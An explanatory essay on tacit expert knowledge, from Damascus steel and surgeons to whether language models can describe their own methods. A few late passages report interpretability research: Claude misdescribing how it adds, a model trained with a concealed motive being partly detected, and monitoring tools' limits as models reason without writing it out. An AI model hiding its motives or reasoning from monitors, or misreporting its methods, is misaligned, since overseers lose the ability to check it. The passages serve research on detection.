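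Wadsworth and Sherby disputed that their recipe had failed, replying in 1992 that Verhoeven had not followed their procedure and had compared his results with an untypical blade, according to Kiel University's *The Great Verhoeven - Wadsworth Jousting Tournament*. A German smith, Käthe Harnecker, had also made patterned blades by 1924. According to the Kiel history, the argument is partly about how "nice" a pattern has to be, which people judge by eye. Verhoeven's group also compared the structures under a microscope, which is a stricter test.

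Experiment supplied the fact that no master could have taught, but the experiments depended on Pendray's existing skill as a smith and on old blades that he and Verhoeven could try to match. Skill mattered because the Indian steel's high phosphorus content makes it liable to crack when forged hot, and smiths in nineteenth-century Paris who tried to forge it failed.

### Fogbank

The United States government had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads, after only about two decades. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of a warhead type last manufactured in 1987. In *Chasing Fogbank*, Desmond (2016) recounts that the plant had closed, the records were lost or incomplete, and the staff who had made Fogbank had gone. Los Alamos National Laboratory later reported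 that the original makers had not known that an impurity mattered, so better records might not have mentioned it.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, put the cost of solving the production problems at $69 million. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. It said, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), that it had needed to rebuild the production process from scratch after many experienced people had retired, and that the new material was at least as good as the old.

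On either account, a largely new workforce succeeded. The $69 million is a poor measure of how much the original makers knew, because GAO blames much of the trouble on management. The new plant opened about a year late, and the NNSA had planned to test the process in an existing pilot plant but did not. In Sourbut's terms, skipping those tests gave up throughput when trials would have been cheapest.

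### Can a model learn from its own trials?

An AI model that recovers a skill by experiment has to learn from what it observes. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, doubts that today's models can do this well enough. People constantly form new hunches as they work, whereas a language model acquires its implicit knowledge during training. After training, its weights stay fixed, and whatever it sees in use goes into its context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

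Agents get around the limit by writing notes for a fresh copy of the model to continue from. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week and relies on each one to leave good notes for the next. Anything a worker sensed but could not put into words is lost. So an agent might run excellent experiments and still fail to build up an expert's tacit knowledge.

The objection assumes that the agent's files contain only what the agent can put into words, but a file can also hold a neural network. An agent that has run 200 trials could train a small network on the results and save it for its successors, which could use it without anyone describing what it had learned. The statistical model in Bayesian optimisation already works this way, using the results of every earlier trial to guide the next choice. However, such a model learns only about the variables that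 somebody chose to record, so a network trained on Pendray's furnace temperatures would not have shown that vanadium mattered.

Developers can also train the next language model on records of the trials. One of Lee's readers wrote that models do no better on a person's own task than the written instructions allow, unless the next model is trained on that task. The person may have to wait months and depend on the developer, but human experts take years to train, and every copy of the new model would have the skill.

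Lee concedes that agents can go through hundreds of cycles of reading and acting in the time a person needs for one, and can leave very detailed notes, so he thinks they might make progress even on fairly challenging problems. He still expects people to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years, because he believes original insights start as hunches nobody can yet express.

Damascus steel is a mixed case for this view. Verhoeven's hunch that trace elements could not matter delayed the work for years. The idea that finally succeeded, that carbide-forming elements might line up the carbide particles, drew on ordinary metallurgy. Verhoeven worked from notebooks and chart recordings, and the answer fits in a sentence, so an AI agent with good notes could have retained it. Pendray's skill at the forge is harder to preserve in notes. An agent would need a robot to practise with, and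 a network trained on that practice to retain what it had learned.

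## Do experts understand their own skill?

Notes can preserve an expert's skill only if the expert knows what to write down. The cyclists Wilbur Wright questioned were wrong about how they steered, and the professional chick sexers were wrong about how many types they needed to tell apart. Psychologists have studied how common such mistakes are by asking people how well they understand something and then asking them to explain it.

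### The original experiments

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, published the experiments that gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name. They taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener, and explained four of them, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski describes the full sequence (Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*):

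1. Participants rated how well they understood each item.
2. They explained in detail how some of the items worked, and after each explanation they rated again how much they had known at the start.
3. They answered questions that experts consider central to understanding the item, and gave another rating.
4. They read a short but thorough explanation by an expert, and rated their original knowledge once more.

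The ratings dropped strongly over the sequence, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. By the second rating, they had tried to explain how a zip works and found that they couldn't, without anyone telling them they were wrong.

Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as the plots of films. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, summarise the results as showing no illusion for procedures and a much weaker one for facts and stories. So the participants did not simply overrate themselves at everything.

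Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why people overestimate their understanding of how things work. People looking at a device can see how some of its parts fit together, and may mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone who understands what a car's brakes do may feel that they also understand the brake lines and pads. An explanation has no obvious end, so it is hard for people to check whether they could complete it. And people rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

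Procedures mostly avoid these problems, because someone who has carried one out, such as baking a cake, has already tested whether they know how. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) point out in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* that people carry out procedures more often than they give explanations, and that they know what the finished result should be.

People who rate their understanding of a device may be rating how well they can operate it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Experts have more reason than most to confuse the two, because they operate the device every day.

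People can use a bicycle without being able to explain how it works. In 2006 the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle by adding the missing parts. Many drew bicycles that nobody could ride. Some, for example, ran the chain around both wheels, which would stop the front wheel from steering.

### What makes the ratings fall

The usual account is that explaining something exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of it. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field* (Zeveney and Marsh, 2016) tested this with mental disorders. Fifty people explained disorders such as depression and schizophrenia, and another 50 listed as many characteristics of each disorder as they could. People's average rating of their own understanding fell from 2.98 to 2.31 after explaining. It hardly changed after listing (2.97 before and 3.02 after), so thinking hard about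 the disorders was evidently not enough to lower it.

Zeveney and Marsh's other experiment compared disorders with devices. People at first rated their understanding of devices higher, but after they tried to explain the subjects, the ratings for disorders and devices no longer differed reliably. In both groups, people who believed that society understood a subject well also tended to rate their own understanding higher. Zeveney and Marsh suggest that people partly mistake what others know for what they know themselves. The correlations fit this idea but support it only weakly, because they were just as strong after the explanations had lowered the ratings.

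*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) later challenged the usual account more directly. Participants rated six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

| What people rated | Experiment 1: devices | Experiment 2: devices | Experiment 3: devices, nature and policy |
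|---|---|---|---|
| The thing they had explained | 3.99 → 3.60 | 3.47 → 3.11 | 4.07 → 3.86 |
| The five things they had not explained | 3.99 → 3.45 | 3.47 → 3.03 | 4.01 → 3.59 |
| All six, after copying a text | no such group | 3.56 → 3.37 | 4.10 → 3.95 |

People who had struggled to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about helicopters. In the third experiment, explaining something from a different subject, such as how snow forms, lowered people's ratings of how well they understood zips. Participants who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but lowered all their other ratings.

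Discovering a gap in their knowledge of zips can't explain why people also feel less sure that they understand snow. Meyers and colleagues suggest that one failure may make people doubt the rest of what they know, or that the illusion may just be ordinary overconfidence. They also describe an unpublished 2015 study by Roeder and Nelson that makes the effect harder to explain. Explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things about as much, although most people can presumably explain how to boil an egg.

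The copying group's ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points between the first and second rating, even though this group explained nothing. That was nearly half the drop after explaining in the second experiment. Studies without such a group have probably overstated the effect of explaining, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a person doesn't understand about any particular thing.

The basic effect has nonetheless held up in recent work by Körner and colleagues, who found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. They also reviewed the evidence for a popular explanation, that thinking about things abstractly hides gaps in understanding, and judged that evidence weak.

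Claims about its consequences have replicated less well. Fernbach et al. (2013) argued that people's false sense of understanding policies contributes to political polarisation, and reported that explaining a policy made people's views more moderate. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments three times. Participants again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their views became no more moderate.

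### Graduates in their own subject

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that whether experts overestimate their ability to explain a topic depends on how they learned it. They distinguished topics people know from everyday familiarity, which they call passive expertise, from topics people have formally studied. Better-educated people accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics. People with similar education overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own university subject, and were surprised by the limits of their understanding after writing a full explanation.

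Fisher and Keil traced this to forgetting. Graduates remembered having once understood the details, but did not realise how many they had forgotten.

The result is a problem for anyone who relies on an expert's confidence, but it applies less directly to tacit knowledge than the paper's title suggests. A graduate who has forgotten how an enzyme works can neither explain it nor use the knowledge, while a surgeon who can't describe how she holds a scalpel still holds it correctly. Both may overestimate what they can explain, but only the surgeon has a skill that her explanation leaves out. Holding a degree in a subject is also different from practising it for twenty years and seeing the results.

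### Scientists

Ylikoski argues that scientists have the illusion too. He treats understanding as an ability, which people can show by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining it. Tacit understanding may be enough for control and prediction, but science also requires people to state the principles. The feeling of having understood is separate from this ability. Ylikoski thinks the feeling is useful mainly as a signal to stop looking, but it can easily come too soon.

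He gives four reasons to expect this in science:

- Scientists think with the same minds as everyone else, and most of what sets their work apart, such as better instruments, does little to help them judge explanations.
- Journals give detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section.
- A participant in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments could compare an answer with an expert's. A scientist at the frontier has nobody to compare with.
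- Scientists depend on colleagues in other specialities, whose understanding they can judge only by indirect signs such as reputation.

Ylikoski presents these as hypotheses, and did not have any scientists rate themselves before and after explaining. The last reason also has an upside. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that scientists' understanding may be about as patchy as laypeople's, and argues that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what other people know. If so, the full explanation of an expert's practice might be spread across the field, with no single expert knowing all of it.

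Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, go further and say that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Their best historical case is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s received a question about dice. Which is most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen? The chance of at least one six from six dice is

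1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.665,

and the same kind of calculation gives 0.619 for twelve dice and 0.597 for eighteen. Newton worked this out correctly. He then gave a reason in words for why the first was most likely, and the reason was wrong. Applied to slightly different versions of the problem, it would have produced wrong answers.

Newton could write out his calculation, so his method was not tacit. But the reason he gave for his answer was not how he had reached it, and a pupil who learned the reason instead of the method would have gone wrong. The same could happen when an engineer interviews an expert and asks for the reasons behind a decision.

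Shiffrin and colleagues also mention aircraft wings. Some specialists say they cannot fully explain why their models of wings work, while others answer that the equations of fluid flow have long been known. Manufacturers still test their designs in wind tunnels. This case is less clearly an illusion, because engineers who test a wing admit they might be wrong about it.

Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that every explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't make a scientist deluded, and that someone who treats a theory as provisional has no illusion about it. Heck recommends formal models to expose gaps, whereas Shiffrin and colleagues warn that a precise model that predicts well strengthens the illusion. They may both be right, because writing a model forces people to spell out each step, but once its predictions succeed, they have less reason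 to ask why.

### What surgeons leave out

Cognitive task analysis measures what people's explanations contain, whereas the rating experiments measure how people feel about them. An interviewer takes an expert through a task step by step, asking at each point what they do, how they do it, what else they might have done, and what they look for when deciding. The interviewer then compares accounts from several experts to build one complete list.

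In 2014 Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California used the method on cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three experts teaching it and later interviewed them. They also interviewed three more surgeons to help draw up a reference list of 46 steps.

| Type of step | Number in the list | Average share the experts left out when teaching |
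|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. When they described the operation unprompted at the start of their interviews, they gave 44% of the 46 steps. The interviewer's questions raised this to 66%.

Three surgeons are a very small sample, and the figures probably overstate what their pupils missed. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they could not count anything a surgeon showed by hand without describing it. A surgeon might also leave out a step because he does the operation differently. But the reference list of 46 steps contains only what at least one surgeon described. If all three do something that none can put into words, it isn't on the list, and the true share of missing knowledge is higher.

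These results seem to contradict Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people have almost no illusion about how well they understand procedures. An operation is a procedure, and experts left out more than half of it. Part of the explanation is that surgery involves more decisions than cooking pasta. The two methods also detect different things. People lower their ratings of their own understanding only if they notice that they are stuck. Someone explaining a zip gets stuck quickly because they don't know what comes next. A surgeon describing an operation may never get stuck, since she can go from one remembered step to the next without noticing the decision she skipped. To find that gap, somebody has to compare her account with a list or have a beginner follow it.

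For the same reason, a surgeon can't easily tell which details a beginner needs. *The curse of knowledge when predicting others’ knowledge* (2023) found that studying a set of facts made people's own experience a less reliable guide to what novices knew. Telling people to rely less on their own knowledge did not help, because they had no other good clues to what novices knew. The laser builders who did not mention the short lead were in a similar position.

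Trainees may learn better from a fuller list of steps. In 2004 George Velmahos and colleagues used a course based on cognitive task analysis to teach some surgical interns how to insert a catheter into a large vein. These interns later did the procedure better than interns who had learned it in the usual way on the wards. But the course also included practice in a skills laboratory, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the list.

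### What an explanation is evidence of

People can perform a skill well even if they explain it badly. The illusion concerns what people can explain, and none of these experiments found that people who explained badly also performed badly. The chick sexers misunderstood their own method but still sexed almost every live bird correctly.

The findings do weaken a different inference. Experts often feel sure that they have deep reasons for a judgement, and listeners often take this as a sign that such reasons exist. How good a sign it is depends on how often experts with only shallow reasons feel the same way. In the form of odds,

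odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (share of experts with deep reasons who claim them) / (share of experts with shallow reasons who claim them).

Suppose a listener thinks an expert's reasons are equally likely to be deep or shallow. If 90% of experts with deep reasons say their reasons are deep, and 10% of those with shallow reasons say the same, the claim raises the probability that the reasons are deep from 50% to 90%. If 75% of those with shallow reasons say it, the probability rises only to about 55%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the experiments suggest that people with shallow understanding claim depth often enough to make the claim weak evidence.

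People say "I just know" about simple skills as well as complex ones, so a listener can't tell from this how deep an expert's skill is. Researchers can judge depth better from what experts do, for instance by comparing their judgements with those of a simple statistical model.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants explained things outside themselves, whereas an expert explaining her own judgement has to describe something that happened in her head, often within a second. She might do worse than they did because she can't take her mind apart as she could a lock, or better because she has made the judgement thousands of times. The surgeons' omissions suggest she would do worse, but the surgeons did not rate their own understanding in that study.

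### What the four positions can take from this

People who believe that expertise resides in bodies and communities can cite the surgeon study as evidence. A student with only a transcript of the lesson would have missed most of the decisions, so it makes sense for students to stand beside the surgeon and watch. But the study does not support the claim that the missing part could never be put into words. When asked ordinary questions, the surgeons described about ten more steps each, and the finished list came entirely from what surgeons said.

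The illusion removes one objection to the view that much expertise is simple, which is that experts are convinced their work is subtle. People have the same conviction about zips. But the experiments do not show that any skill is simple. Forty-six steps fit on a page or two, yet a single step such as "find the right place to cut" may take years to learn to do reliably.

The findings are least informative about whether a strong reasoner could work everything out. An expert's failure to give a reason is not evidence that the reason cannot be found. For example, physics explains counter-steering well, although cyclists do not. Some of the clinical knowledge the surgeons left out may be in anatomy textbooks, but none of these studies gave a reasoner the textbooks and asked for the missing steps. The use of wind tunnels also suggests that tests are sometimes needed even when the equations are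 known.

If experts leave out steps without noticing, people trying to recover a skill by experiment have good reason not to rely on interviews and need another way to find those steps. But the number of missing steps doesn't measure how difficult or dangerous it would be to find them by trial and error. In an emergency operation, trial and error would put the patient at unacceptable risk, so a newcomer would have to use a simulator or watch surgeons at work.

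### An experiment that would measure all three

These disagreements last partly because researchers have usually measured explanation, performance and complexity in different people. One experiment could measure all three in the same experts. A suitable skill is judging from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous, because a biopsy gives something close to ground truth. It could run like this:

1. Forty dermatologists rate from 1 to 7 how fully they could explain their judgements, and say how many features they think they use.
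2. Each judges 500 moles with known biopsy results, including a separate set of rare types. A hundred of the photographs appear twice, to show how consistent each dermatologist is.
3. Each writes instructions for a beginner and repeats the rating. A comparison group copies out a text before repeating the rating, as in the study by Meyers and colleagues, and writes its instructions afterwards.
4. An interviewer uses cognitive task analysis to produce a second, fuller set of instructions from each dermatologist.
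5. Medical students judge new photographs before and after reading one set of instructions. Others judge them twice without instructions, to show how much practice alone helps.
6. Researchers fit models of increasing size to each dermatologist's judgements, from a rule with one feature to a large neural network that works from the photographs. They test each model on photographs it has not seen.

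Performance is the dermatologist's accuracy. Complexity is the size of the smallest model that is as accurate as the dermatologist and agrees with her about as often as she agrees with herself. The quality of an explanation is the share of the gap between beginner and expert that it closes:

(students after reading − students before) / (expert − students before)

If students score 60% before reading the instructions and 70% after, and the dermatologist scores 85%, the instructions have closed 40% of the gap (10 of 25 points). In the chick-sexing study, the figure on the pictures was about 200%, because beginners improved from 60.5% to 84% after reading the sheet, while the professionals scored 72%. But that sheet came from researchers who had studied an expert. The professionals' own instructions might have closed far less of the gap, and comparing steps 3 and 4 would show how much of any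 such difference good questions can make up.

The results would distinguish cases that now look alike. If a three-feature rule matched a dermatologist whose instructions taught students almost nothing, her skill would be simple but badly explained. Her skill would probably be complex if only the large network matched her, even if her instructions were fluent. If dermatologists matched by the small rule rated their own reasons as deep as those who needed the network rated theirs, listeners could safely ignore such ratings.

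The experiment could overestimate a skill's complexity, because there might be a short rule that none of the researchers thought to try, as there was for years with the chicks. It could therefore prove that a skill is simpler than it looks, but not that it is as complex as the expert believes. The researchers should also report results for rare moles separately, because a short rule could match a dermatologist on 98% of cases and miss the dangerous 2% that patients most need her to catch.

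## Can AI models state what they know?

Language models describe their own methods when asked, and their descriptions sound as confident as those of human experts. In one case that researchers traced in detail, the model's description was wrong.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds two-digit numbers. They built a copy of the model out of components that are easier to interpret, and followed how these influenced one another on the way to an answer. For 36 + 59, they found two routes running side by side:

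- One route deals in rough sizes. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and places the sum somewhere in the nineties.
- The other route deals only in last digits. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and gets a number ending in 5.

Neither route is enough alone. But if the rough route puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the other route gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

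When the team asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the team had found that Claude used a different one. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which mostly describe carrying, but to get sums right it had to find a method that suits a neural network, which no text describes. Claude's mistake resembles that of Wilbur Wright's cyclists, who could steer but explained wrongly how they did it.

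Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of papers on how models work internally, reported evidence in October 2025 that models can sometimes detect their own internal states. Researchers added the pattern for a known concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. Some self-reports therefore depend on the model's internal state, but noticing a concept is much easier than describing a method.

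### Davies's three conditions

A system can behave as if it followed a rule without containing anything that corresponds to the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might be using the ears or the pupils, and its correct answers don't show which. The philosopher Martin Davies therefore proposed in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if the rule describes something inside it that causes its behaviour. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can meet Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge.

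| Condition | In plain words | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic description | The inputs and outputs mean something. | Both are text, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris". |
| Causal systematicity | One internal mechanism handles all the inputs that express the same fact, instead of a separate one for each sentence. | Changing one stored fact also changes the model's answers to paraphrases, and mostly leaves other facts alone. |
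| Syntactic structure | Inputs with the same meaning share a feature that sets off that mechanism. | Models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. |

Davies thought neural networks would fail the last condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no identical feature is present every time. Budding replies that the representations need only be similar enough to set off the same mechanism. This change is reasonable, but it makes her case depend almost entirely on the evidence for causal systematicity.

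That evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts inside GPT-J, an early language model. They located a part of the network that seemed to store where the Eiffel Tower is, and changed its numbers so that the model said the tower was in Rome. The model also gave this answer to differently worded questions. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or disturbed unrelated facts. Another group later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored there.

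Davies's sense of "tacit" also differs from the usual one. GPT-J can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but this knowledge is tacit in Davies's sense because a programmer cannot read the fact directly from the network. If Budding is right, a model contains something definite for researchers to find, whatever it says about itself. The addition study fits this, because the component that combines a 6 with a 9 was also active when the model had to work out the year a journal volume appeared.

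### Models that state a rule and misapply it

Claude could add but misdescribed its method. The opposite failure is also common. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it:

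- When the models had to say whether an example fitted the concept, just over a quarter of their answers were wrong. Guessing would have got half wrong.
- When they had to produce an example that met certain requirements, 40% of their attempts failed.
- When they had to change an example so that it did or did not fit, 40% failed again.

GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then judged correctly that they did not rhyme.

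Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human would answer like this, and that exams written for people therefore overstate what models understand. But they did not give people the same tests. They only gave examples of failures they thought people would avoid. Some people do resemble Ryle's chess player, who recites every maxim and still plays badly. Many people who can define a sonnet could not write one, though they would probably notice if their lines didn't rhyme.

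Contradictions of that kind are better evidence of something unusual. Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples or deliberate non-examples of a concept, then later asked the same models to classify them. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers in about a third of cases. The rate was only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing questions, more than the average, so a model can be consistent and still misapply a concept.

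Newer models show a similar gap on harder material. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested models on 400 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of the puzzles. The researchers also asked each model to use the rule in five other ways: write it as a computer program, sort valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from the second grid to the first. Across these three models and two others, the share of puzzles on which a model managed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share it solved.

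Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that succeeds at each of five tasks 90% of the time, independently, will succeed at all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. But Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted rules they had written correctly, which arithmetic doesn't explain. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training, the models passed all five tasks just 1–8% of the time. Most of the models ran with limits on how long they could reason, and might have done better with more time.

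A smaller test suggests one way this can happen. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) put three models in invented worlds with their own physical laws. None of the 15 trials passed every stage. Typically, a model named the new law correctly but then, evidently out of habit, calculated with a formula from ordinary physics.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

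If a model's own account of what it knows is unreliable, researchers can look for the knowledge directly. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human.

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions, meaning particular weighted combinations of its numbers, that might correspond to chess concepts.
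2. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI program, as a check that it contained something useful.
3. They also compared the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games, and kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human play.
4. They chose positions that illustrated each concept well, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them along with AlphaZero's moves.

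All four grandmasters did better afterwards. The result is encouraging but small. The researchers compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction involving few of the network's numbers, so they would have missed more complicated knowledge.

The grandmasters learned what AlphaZero knew from examples, as an apprentice learns by watching a master, without anyone first having to put it into words. But they already knew a great deal about chess, and a beginner shown the same positions might have learned nothing from them.

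### Turning a model's activity into text

Other researchers want the words. While a language model is working, its state at any moment is a long list of numbers called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The score is

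1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean),

so 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the next, the description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The couplet then ended with the new rhyme about half the time, which is good evidence that the description reflected a real plan.

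The method can also uncover things a model is hiding, which in Collins's terms would be relational knowledge. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a concealed motive. An AI investigator using the method found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

But many of the descriptions are false. The tool sometimes invents phrases that are nowhere in the text the model was reading. According to Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, quoted in an outside test called *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, claims about a text's general theme were right 64% of the time, and claims about specific details were right 24% of the time. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

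A description can score well on this test and still be false. Before the main training, the developers give the tool example descriptions to imitate. The testers, working with a much smaller model, used deliberately false examples instead. The resulting tool scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, though 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. One probable reason is that the false descriptions still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A tool trained only on the part of the description about the last word scored 0.67.

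Even an accurate description of this kind does not explain a skill. It shows what a model is representing at one moment, such as a planned rhyme, but not how the model chose that rhyme. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved another tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The improved version recovers more of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but someone still has to work out how one step leads to the next.

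Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain fully how models work, towards safety research that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Full explanations had proved hard to get, while turning a model's internal activity into text had gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had announced a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what a model writes.

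### How to tell whether an explanation is the right one

A model might therefore recover an expert's skill by experiment without making it any more explicit. Someone who asked the model for its method might get the textbook version, as the researchers did with addition, and mistake it for the method the model had discovered, which could be worse than getting no answer.

A network is at least easier to study than a human expert, because researchers can copy it, alter one part, and run it on thousands of cases without harming anyone. To test an explanation of its behavior, they need cases where that explanation predicts something rival explanations don't.

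For example, suppose researchers disable whatever part of a model combines the 6 and the 9 in 36 + 59. If the model carries digits, it would lose the carried 1 along with the last digit, and its answer would tend to fall into the eighties. If it uses two separate routes, its answer should stay close to 95 but often end in the wrong digit. Researchers should also check that the change doesn't affect unrelated abilities, since general damage could produce wrong sums too.

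Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in new cases. Researchers often use a second language model as the predictor because it is cheap. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that this predictor can succeed without using the explanation, in which case its success shows nothing about whether the explanation is true. The test should therefore include one comparison group that gets no explanation and another that gets a plausible but false one.

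The most demanding test is to write a simple program that follows only the explanation, and compare its mistakes with the model's. Mistakes are useful here because carrying digits and combining two routes give the same correct answers but can produce different errors. For example, 32 + 54 involves no carrying, so a program that carries digits can't get it wrong by forgetting a carry. A program that combines two routes could still answer 96 instead of 86 if its rough estimate were too high. If the model makes that kind of mistake about as often as the two-route program, and on the same sums, the two-route explanation is probably close to what the model does.

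## Can a model pass an expert's skill to a novice?

Instructions can help a beginner even if they do not describe how the expert does the work. Researchers have tested whether models can help maths tutors, customer support workers and people new to laboratories in this way. Models helped most where the work was writing, and much less where people had to use their hands.

### Guidance drawn from tutoring conversations

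*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between maths tutors and children in first to fifth grade. Each conversation stopped at a child's mistake and came with the reply a novice tutor had sent and the reply an expert would have sent instead.

They gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort, asking questions that lead the child to the mistake, and encouraging another attempt. The rival guidance came from other researchers, who had interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and condensed their accounts into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy from a list, and identify the purpose of that strategy.

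Next, 456 people who had never tutored maths each wrote replies to five mistakes. They all saw three expert replies first, and most also read one of four guides. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap in the table is the expert's average score minus the novice's for the same mistake.

| Guidance the novices read | Novices | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|---|
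| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations but limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| The expert tutors' own | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the conversations with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The experts' guidance closed about half of the gap between novices and experts, and the best of GPT-4o's guides closed all of it. That guide beat the experts' by 0.52 points, a difference that chance would not easily produce. But each gap is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, so the novices may not have matched the experts.

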